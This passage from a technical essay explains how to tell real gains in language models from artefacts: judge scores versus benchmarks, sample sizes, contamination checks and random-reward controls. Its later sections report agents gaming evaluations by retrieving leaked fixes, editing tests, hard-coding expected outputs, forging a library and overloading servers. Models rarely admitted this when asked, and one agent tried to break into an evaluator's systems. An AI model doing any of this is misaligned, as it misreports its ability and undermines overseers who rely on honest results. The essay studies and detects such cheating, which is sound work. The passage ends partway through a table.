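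A correlation between finished models also doesn't show what happens when one of them gets more training. RSI Arena has data on both. After the first stage, the ten assistants' progress on benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their human ratings. WildBench, which uses a judge, matched the human ratings most closely, at 0.95. The model with the best score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition came eighth in the human ratings. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The median human rating rose by 28 points relative to NVIDIA's own assistant, which was built from the same base model, but median progress on the benchmarks rose by only 2% of the distance between the base model and that assistant.

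The changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.19, so models that gained more in human preference didn't tend to improve more on benchmarks. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Still, a developer can't assume that a benchmark that ranks finished models in roughly the right order will also reflect a gain in human preference.

### A gain that survived

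Training a model against a judge can raise its scores on benchmarks with fixed answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model from Gnani.AI for English and eight Indian languages. In one experiment, the researchers trained an unreleased version against a judge that compared pairs of final answers for helpfulness without seeing the reasoning behind them.

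| Benchmark | Subject | Change after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +13.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | +8.8 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | +5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | +5.8 |
| Several tests combined | Mathematics | +2.7 |

The judge did not score these benchmarks, so its preferences cannot explain the gains. But the trained model also left fewer answers empty or unfinished on most of the benchmarks that Raj and colleagues monitored. That is useful, but it isn't the same as knowing more science. A tester can partly separate the two by allowing both versions longer answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, repeated questions with a limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) when an answer had hit the original limit. The reward in the Gnani.AI experiment also covered repetition, the choice of script and the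 length of the reasoning, so the judge may not account for all of the gains.

The same training appeared to ruin another ability. Scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tests in which the model has to copy a short answer from a passage. The right words were still there about as often as before, but the model now put them in a full sentence. These tests use a score called F1, which for a single answer is

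2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the key)

If the key has two words and the model gives exactly those two, F1 is 100%. If the model adds 12 words, F1 is 4/16, or 25%, although a reader would still find the right answer. One assistant in RSI Arena lost 18 points of benchmark progress in the second stage, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required.

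At least one drop in the Gnani.AI experiment reflected more than a change in format. When asked to translate into English, the model answered in the right script 98.6% of the time before training and 24.5% of the time afterward. After training, it often copied the original text instead of translating it. Reading a few dozen answers would be enough to tell this failure from a harmless formatting problem.

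### How large the test has to be

Suppose a model gets about half of 500 questions right. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, if they are independent, is √2 times as large, or 3.2 points. At the usual 95% level, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that amount, or about 6 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

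A paired comparison can detect a smaller gain. The old and new versions answer the same 500 questions, and the tester looks only at those that exactly one version got right. If these make up 20% of the test, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20 / 500), or 2.0 points, and the threshold falls to about 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of that shared variation.

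For right-or-wrong results, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists. If the new version gains b questions and loses c, the test compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with 3.84. Here 100 answers changed. If the new version gained 60 and lost 40, the result is 400/100, or 4, which just passes. An exact calculation is slightly stricter and requires 61 gains and 39 losses.

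Four points is the smallest *observed* gain that passes. A model whose true gain is 4 points will fall short about half the time through bad luck. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ, the test needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (share of answers that change) / δ²

If 20% of answers change, a benchmark needs about 980 questions to detect a gain of 4 points and about 3,900 to detect a gain of 2. Under different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions, and he therefore suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

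Asking each question several times makes it possible to detect smaller gains on a small benchmark. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest gain that a test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the Gnani.AI model's gain of 5.8 points there is weak evidence by itself. Its gain of 8.8 points on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, is much stronger evidence.

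Related questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the relatedness tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true margin of error would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published one.

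A small test that finds no clear gain can't show that a claimed gain is false. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the new version correctly answers 55 that the old version got wrong, but misses 45 that the old version got right. The difference is 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6, so a developer who claims a 5-point gain could still be right. To show that any gain is too small to matter, the tester should decide in advance how large a gain would matter, then check that the whole interval lies below that size.

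### Reading the two scores together

With a judge's score and a benchmark score for both versions of the model, there are four possible outcomes.

| Judge's score | Benchmark score | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The ability improved, or the model learned to finish its answers or follow the expected format |
| Up | Flat | The judge rewarded style, the model improved at something the benchmark doesn't cover, or the benchmark was too small |
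| Flat | Up | The judge overlooked a real improvement or was already giving top scores, or the model only learned the format |
| Flat | Flat | The model did not improve, or neither test could detect the improvement |

When both scores rise, the benchmark is evidence only for the improvement it measures. If the judge's score rises by 20 points and the benchmark's by 3, the model has probably improved, but most of the 20 points may still come from the judge rewarding style. Subtracting 3 from 20 won't show how many points came from style, because the two scales measure different things.

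After DPO, the Tulu model's judge-assigned score on Arena-Hard nearly tripled, but its benchmark scores for instruction following and safety barely moved, and its world-knowledge score fell slightly. These results are good evidence against a claim that the model knows more. They are weaker evidence against a claim that it follows instructions better, because the instruction-following score has a wide margin of error.

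Conversely, when the benchmark score rises but the judge's score stays flat, the fault may lie with the judge rather than the benchmark. Feuer and colleagues' judge deducted only 13% when every answer contained an important error, so its score would presumably rise little if training removed such errors. A developer who selected models by that score alone might discard a real improvement in accuracy.

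### When better style is the improvement

Tone, clarity and helpfulness are real qualities that a multiple-choice test mostly misses. In RSI Arena, the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 rating points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind, which corresponds to a rise from about 23% to 45% of the votes between them. These ratings are already adjusted for length and formatting. The assistant's median answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508, and people may have had good reason to prefer the fuller answers even if its benchmark scores stayed flat.

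If the benefit is clearer answers, the developer should claim only an improvement in clarity, and should measure clarity separately from knowledge. One way to do this is to keep the content the same and change only the style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with 30 pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Four of the five model judges chose it between 74% and 97% of the time, and readability doesn't seem to justify a preference that large. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure. With only 60 human verdicts, the 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so people may have a modest preference for formatting or none at all.

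A direct test of clarity would measure what readers learn. The tester could randomly assign people to read explanations from either the old or the new model, then give everyone the same quiz with fixed answers. If the new explanations are clearer, their readers should score higher, or score the same after less reading time. If readers rate the new explanations more highly but learn no more from them, the developer can claim only that the new style is more pleasant, not that it is clearer.

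## Checking whether benchmark questions give away their answers

Fixed answers keep a judge's taste out of the score, but contamination or the wording of the questions can still give the answers away. To find such cues, testers take away something that a solver should need, such as the question itself, and see whether the model still succeeds. (An agent can also find answers in its working files, which calls for a different check.)

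A cue inflates a model's gain only if it helps the new version more than the old one. Suppose a model rises from 60% to 68% after training. If its score without the questions stays at 35%, the cue helped both versions and doesn't explain the 8-point gain. If that score rises from 35% to 43%, the cue may explain the whole gain. Evaluators therefore have to test both versions with and without the questions.

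### Hiding the question

The partial-input test became well known through work on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* recounts this history. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a model on truncated items that lacked the information needed to work out the answer, and the model still beat chance. Poliak and colleagues got similar results on other datasets that year, using only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. Single words such as "not" often predicted the answer. In 2019 Niven and Kao showed that BERT, an early language model, relied on such words in a test about arguments. When they rewrote the items to break the link between the words and the answers, BERT performed poorly.

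A tester can check a multiple-choice benchmark by deleting the questions and giving the model only the options. Cao, Pan and colleagues did this in *Does Question Really Matter?* (2026) with six benchmarks and 17 open models from 2023 and 2024. None of the models had chat training, since chat models may refuse to answer when there is no question. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B scored 82.7% with the questions and 48.8% without them. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 89.2% with the questions and 74.9% without them. Both benchmarks have four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%.

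Cao and colleagues investigated why models could often pick the right answer from the options alone. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models were not simply favouring a position. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions cut Qwen2-72B's options-only score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%, which suggested that the models recognised particular sets of options. They then trained a small Llama model on the test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% in 15 others. They concluded that contamination was the main cause.

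The experiment shows that contamination can produce high options-only scores, but not that it caused the published models' high scores. People who write wrong options often make them variations on the right one, so the option that has most in common with the others is a good guess. Swapping in unrelated options removes that clue too. Sometimes the options alone test the intended knowledge. If only one of four statements about the heart is true, a model that knows anatomy can pick it without seeing the question.

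The same ambiguity affects the tool that Cao and colleagues built to detect contaminated questions. It shuffles the options four times and flags a question if the model picks the right answer at least twice without seeing the question. If a model guessed at random, the tool would flag 26% of four-option questions. The precision and recall reported for their trial imply that the tool flagged about 1,300 of 5,000 clean questions, also 26%. Removing flagged questions lowered the models' HellaSwag scores by 23 points on average, but some of that fall was inevitable because the tool discards questions that the models found easy or guessed correctly.

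### Changing the fact that decides the answer

A tester can change a fact, instead of hiding it, so that a different answer becomes correct. In February 2026 people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots answered "walk", even though the car had to be there. But a model that answers "drive" may only be defaulting to the safer option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differ by one small edit, such as "couch" to "lamp", that reverses the sensible choice.

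Claude Opus 4.6 always chose correctly when the hidden constraint applied, the best result of the ten models. When the constraint was absent, the model still acted as if it were present 18% of the time. Averaging the two halves gave it 91% and fourth place. GPT-5.4 fell from 92% to about 80%. The people who validated the questions averaged 93%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because their agreement determined which questions were kept. All ten models scored higher on the half that ordinary tests use, so a training method that only made a model more cautious could appear to have improved its reasoning.

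### When simple word counts predict the answer

Hiding part of a question can only expose cues in the part that remains. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* uses a broader method. It trains logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the answers to questions from 19 benchmarks. The classifier's inputs are counts of the single words and word pairs in the questions, along with measures such as readability, and it is tested on questions held back from training. It cannot follow an argument or apply a law, so any success must come from regularities in the wording.

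They measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and a kappa of 0.6 means 80%. The classifier's kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of those, one about corporate lobbying and one about the positions of objects.

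These results show that a shortcut exists, but they don't show whether language models use it. The classifier learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled questions from the same benchmark, and a language model that never saw them would have to learn the pattern elsewhere. To look for signs that models use the shortcut, the researchers split each test into questions the classifier got right and questions it got wrong, then compared the scores of 44 language models on the two parts. Models from several companies did somewhat better on the questions the classifier got right. After correction for the number of model families, the evidence was strongest for Meta and OpenAI, with p-values of 0.059, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The questions the classifier got right may also have been easier for other reasons.

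To find out whether a particular model depends on a cue, a tester can do what Niven and Kao did and rewrite questions so that the cue points to a wrong answer. If the score does not drop, the model does not depend on that cue. It may still depend on another, since word pairs are only one kind of regularity and a low kappa does not rule out subtler ones.

### Completing a question from memory

A model that has memorised a benchmark can often complete its questions when given only the first part. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a mathematics problem and counted how often the models produced the remaining 40% word for word.

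| Problems completed exactly (%) | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two sets on the right are newer than the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of their text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless Qwen had memorized the problems, since the missing text usually contains information needed to solve them.

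The comparison model matters because some endings are easy to guess. With 80% of each problem visible, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and all three models completed 4% or 5% of the new LiveMathBench problems. A tester who looked only at Qwen's score of 65.8% under the same condition would overstate how much it had memorised. A model that scores near zero may still have seen a translation or paraphrase of the problems, or remember a solution without remembering the exact wording of the problem.

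Questions written after the model's training data ended avoid these difficulties, but a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder. Testing several models on both old and new questions can help by showing whether one model's score drops much more than the others'.

Altered questions stay closer to the original difficulty. Changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorised answer wrong but leaves the method intact. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when the numbers change, although it approaches the problems differently when they are retold as another story. So the model has memorised many of the questions and can also solve others of the same kind, and a tester can't work out from a high completion rate how much of its score depends on memory.

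### A placebo for reinforcement learning

Shao and colleagues used random rewards as a control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on mathematics problems outside MATH-500, changing only the rule for giving a reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
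| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | +27.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, so the 29-point gain in the top row can't all be credited to learning from correct answers. With random rewards, OLMo and Llama models barely improved or got worse. Random rewards also helped Qwen less on new questions. On AIME 2025, the false and weaker rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

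The training method, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If a coin toss decides the rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. The fact that most of the rewarded answers were right doesn't explain how the model could learn from random rewards, because most of the penalised answers were right too.

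Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much a word's probability can change in one round. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.50 can move between 0.40 and 0.60. Once it passes either limit, the method ignores further updates in that direction. A word with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit its upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping limits only its decreases. Increases and decreases then no longer cancel, and words that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, though some runs rose or fell by chance.

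### Old habits or old questions

Random rewards may raise the score by strengthening something the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of writing Python code while it reasons, even though it has no way to run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28% of the rest. (The paper elsewhere gives the accuracy of answers without code as 35%, which doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

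The increased use of code accounts for about half of the 21-point gain. If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, using code 95.6% of the time would have raised the overall score by 10 points, to about 59.5%. Penalising code eliminated the gain from rewarding boxed answers, but left the gain from rewarding wrong answers intact on MATH-500. Other changes, such as less repetition, may have contributed.

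Prompting alone, without any training, could also make the model use code more. When Shao and colleagues made it begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell by 21.6. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as the random rewards did. This strengthens Chandak and colleagues' complaint that such papers use baselines that are too low, because a gain that a nonsense prompt can match is weak evidence of learning.

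Wu and colleagues accept the clipping mechanism but think it mainly brings out memorised answers. They built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 and 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. With random rewards, its performance was unstable and made little or no lasting progress, and with reversed rewards it collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's mathematical ability can't explain the MATH-500 result, because if it did, random rewards should have improved the model's performance on RandomCalculation too.

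However, newness is not the only difference between long arithmetic and MATH-500. The model assigned much lower probabilities to its words on the 10-step problems, typically around 0.5, and at that level clipping has hardly any effect. Random rewards should therefore do little there whether the earlier gain came from memory or from habit. The reward also differed, giving partial credit for answers close to the right one. Testing new problems in the style of MATH-500 with the original reward would better separate the explanations.

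Other researchers reject parts of both accounts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that clipping is too weak to teach the model directly and argue that it instead makes the answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would be surprising if Qwen's memory of MATH-500 were the only cause. The same paper cites Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward runs did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that used random strings as questions. The results of training with random rewards differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction contained no test question to remember, so this result favours habit over memory as the explanation.

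*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Habit and memory could also both contribute. A developer who wants to know whether a new reward teaches anything doesn't need to choose between them, since a random reward brings out either one. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that gains of this kind don't reflect real improvements in capability, and the ICML 2026 conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such rewards as a routine control.

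The random-reward control needs the same prompts and number of training steps as the real run, and several seeds because random-reward results vary a great deal. Even then, subtracting the control's gain from the real run's gain gives only a rough estimate of the real reward's effect. If both runs come close to the highest score the model can reach on that benchmark, the difference will be small even if the real reward taught it a lot.

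### Training on the test itself

Developers usually treat a gain on a benchmark's test questions as real if the model trained only on its separate training questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, check how much protection this gives. They train one copy of a model on the training questions and another, the "oracle", on the test questions, then give both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

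(oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

The table gives the results of reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten test runs.

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Trained on training questions (%) | Trained on test questions (%) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
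| HeadQA (healthcare) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

Practising on the test brought almost no advantage. When the same model learned by imitating written answers, the gap ranged from 5% to 36%. However, imitation also made the model worse, which complicates the comparison. On MATH, even the copy that had imitated answers to the test questions scored 64.2%, below the untrained model. The HeadQA figures also need checking, because the paper gives identical scores for the untrained models and the models that imitated answers to the test questions.

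A small gap between training and test scores is normally a good sign, because what the model learned from the training questions worked about as well on questions it had not practised. It does not prove that the gains are fake. Reinforcement learning also gives a model little opportunity to memorise, since the reward only indicates whether an attempt was right. But the small gap does mean that keeping the test questions separate adds little protection here, because the two sets may be so alike that a narrow trick learned on one works on the other.

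A small gap can't rule out earlier contamination either. If a model memorised the test before reinforcement learning began, practising on it again would add little. Chen, Zhang and colleagues dismiss this possibility because training raised the scores well above the baseline, but the random-reward experiments show that scores can rise on memorised questions too. The similarly small gaps they found with a Llama model and on other subjects are better evidence against earlier contamination.

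To test how well the learning generalized, they trained the same 7B model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five progressively less similar sets. Its gain over the untrained model shrank from 7.25 points on the nearest set to 1.25 on the fourth, and became a loss of 2.5 on the farthest. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems and could be chance, but the steady decline is more convincing. In another test, they changed a rule of mathematics, such as the order of operations, and told the model to use the new rule. The 7B model trained on MATH scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. They don't report the untrained model's score, so the result shows a weakness but doesn't establish that training caused it.

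### Which checks to run first

The cheapest checks need no training of the language model, and their results can make the expensive ones unnecessary. A sensible order is:

1. Run both versions of the model with the prompt that suits each best. If the gain disappears, there is nothing left to explain.
2. Hide the question, or the part needed to answer it, and compare the two versions' scores with each other and with the best score available from guessing. On a test where 60% of the answers are "no", that is 60%.
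3. Train a simple classifier on the wording. If it predicts the answers, see whether the gain is concentrated in the questions it gets right.
4. Ask the model to complete truncated questions, and give the same task to a model from another developer.
5. Test both versions on fresh questions, and on altered questions where the correct answer has changed. Do this even if the earlier checks find nothing, because each of them can miss a cue.
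6. If the gain came from reinforcement learning, repeat the training with random rewards, and try the real reward on a second family of models.
7. Measure the Oracle Performance Gap if the claim rests on test questions from the same benchmark as the training questions. Leave this until last, because it requires another full training run and produces a model that has practised on the test and is no use for anything else.

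## Checking agent runs for leaked answers and signs of a test

A model that only writes text can get a cue from its prompt or its training. An agent can also read files, run code and often search the web, so it may find the solution or a way to fool the grading program. But it also leaves a transcript of its actions, so a tester can often see where an answer came from.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past test runs for such cases. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* distinguishes leaked solutions from "grader gaming", in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Even if the questions are newer than the model, and so can't have contaminated its training data, a solution can still leak to the agent during the test.

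### Bugs that someone has already fixed

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of real bugs from public software projects. The agent gets the code as it was before the fix, and a program then checks the agent's version with the tests written for the real fix. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset, noticed that agents could find later changes, including fixes, in the project history supplied with each task. The fixes are also on the public web.

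At first, few agents used leaked answers. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, CAISI found two that OpenAI's o3 had solved by reading a newer version of the code, and no such cases for four other models. Newer agents do this far more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

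Cursor then removed the project history, blocked web access except to install software packages, and reran the tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The table gives results for another version of the test, SWE-bench Multilingual, with the Claude and GPT models at their highest effort settings.

| Model | Sources open (%) | Sources closed (%) |
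|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points with the sources open and by 6.0 with them closed, so about 60% of the apparent gain depended on access to those sources. Some of that access may have been legitimate, since closing the web also removes ordinary documentation. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

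Training can create this kind of gain if the training tasks have the same leak. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can earn rewards during reinforcement learning by looking up future fixes. The trained model may then search for fixes during the test, while the untrained one does not. The problem continued after the first repairs. *Maco-RL* (November 2026) describes agents that, in both training and test runs, recovered the required code from project history or leftover copies on the machine.

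### Removing the source and running again

An agent that copies an answer may have been able to solve the task without it. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score. But blocking access to the sources lowered its score by only 14 points.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define a success as a shortcut if the answer passes only while the hint or loophole is present. In one of their experiments, the prompt for a mathematics problem included a note that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer. To check for a shortcut, the tester removes the note and runs the model again. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any number divisible by 5 as well as the right answer. Here the tester rescores the same answer with a verifier that accepts only the right answer.

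*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied the published solution word for word in 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 were shortcuts by Zhang and colleagues' definition, and they account for 16 percentage points on the 731-task test. That count may be slightly too high, because agents vary from run to run and the model might have failed some of the 114 on a second attempt even with GitHub open. Rerunning the tasks under the original conditions would show how many.

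When nobody reruns the suspect tasks, the result can depend on how the tester counts the original runs. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting every cheating run as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, and discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

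Anthropic had a milder version of the problem with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In a correction to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified 11 problems that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways. After it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score almost four times as much.

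### Graders that reject good work

Faulty graders can lower scores as well as raise them. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or dropped 480 of them.

| Main fault | Tasks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the grading program or the machine setup | 247 | Can fail correct work |
| Tests require something the task never mentions | 141 | Can fail correct work |
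| Tests contradict the task | 15 | Can fail correct work |
| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Can pass incomplete work |
| Task gives away the solution or the tests | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

In one task, the tests covered only how a new storage feature handled errors, so a version that stored nothing would have passed. In another, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the tests expected "Sample". After Dan and colleagues added the missing detail to the instructions, all the leading agents solved the task.

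Closing leaks therefore lowers scores, and repairing unfair tests raises them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark, but the difference between that score and an older model's score on the original would reflect changes in both the model and the test.

The original grader also ran on the machine the agent had just used, where anything the agent had altered could affect the result. Dan and colleagues now transfer only the agent's code changes to a clean copy and grade them there. This exposed several runs in which an agent could not download a software library and forged one that passed on its own machine but failed on the clean one. Regrading cannot catch a forgery inside the submitted code, so the team inspects that code separately.

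Even on a clean machine, an agent can cheat if the grader checks for the wrong thing. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular security flaw, and in some tasks the sign of success is that a server stops responding. Some agents overloaded the server instead of exploiting the flaw. Hamin and Edelman found that at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench runs had succeeded by cheating, compared with 0.3% or less for each type of cheating on two other benchmarks.

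### Tasks that cannot be solved honestly

Shortcuts are easier to recognise when no honest answer can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They instructed the agent not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if it found one that was wrong. To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, they ran both the original fix and the unrepaired code against the new tests and removed any task that either one passed, leaving 349 tasks in each version.

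GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected output.

Small changes to the setup had large effects. When the agents could stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. This may be because hidden tests can require details the agent has no way of knowing, as they did in 141 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

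An agent has less reason to cheat on a task it can solve, so GPT-5's 76% cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that 76% of its successes on ordinary tasks are false. Suppose an agent solves half of the ordinary tasks honestly and cheats successfully on 10% of the rest, for a score of 55%. If training raises that 10% to 40%, the score rises to 70% with no gain in ability, just as it does when a judge begins to accept more wrong answers.

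A developer can check for this by adding impossible tasks to the benchmark and comparing the old and new models' pass rates on them. Those rates probably overstate c, because Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks, and the ordinary tasks an agent can't solve are mostly hard.

### Reading successful runs

Testers need to read transcripts of successes as well as failures. Failures reveal unfair tests. When Dan and colleagues had a model read the failed runs of four agents, it flagged 39 tasks that a review of the task files had missed. Leaks and tricks are more likely to appear in successful runs, where nothing seems to have gone wrong.

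Testers usually have too many transcripts to read themselves, so they have other models search them first. According to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, this search became more reliable when the reviewing models could compare the transcripts with the intended solution. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much cheating such reviewers miss, using runs that had passed impossible tasks. Two Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One agent got past the reviewer by describing behaviour that contradicted the task as "backward compatibility". If a reviewer catches half of all cheating and flags 10% of successes, all correctly, then about 20% of successes involved cheating.

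Asking an agent whether it broke the rules is no substitute for checking its runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on finding strings of text hidden in simulated computer systems, and all five sometimes broke the rules. The Decoder, citing AISI's chart, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models described these actions as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often did not mention them in their written reasoning.

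These figures count attempts, many of which fail, so a high rate does not by itself discredit a score. AISI also reads the transcripts by hand, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results. A failed attempt can still be serious. In a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

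### Notices that reveal a test

Some cues reveal that a test is under way without giving away answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how such cues affect refusals. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, and added one of several notes to each request. A judge that could not see the note decided whether the model had refused. The table shows the change in refusals compared with a version without a note.

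| Note added to the request | Refusals of harmful requests (points) | Refusals of harmless requests (points) |
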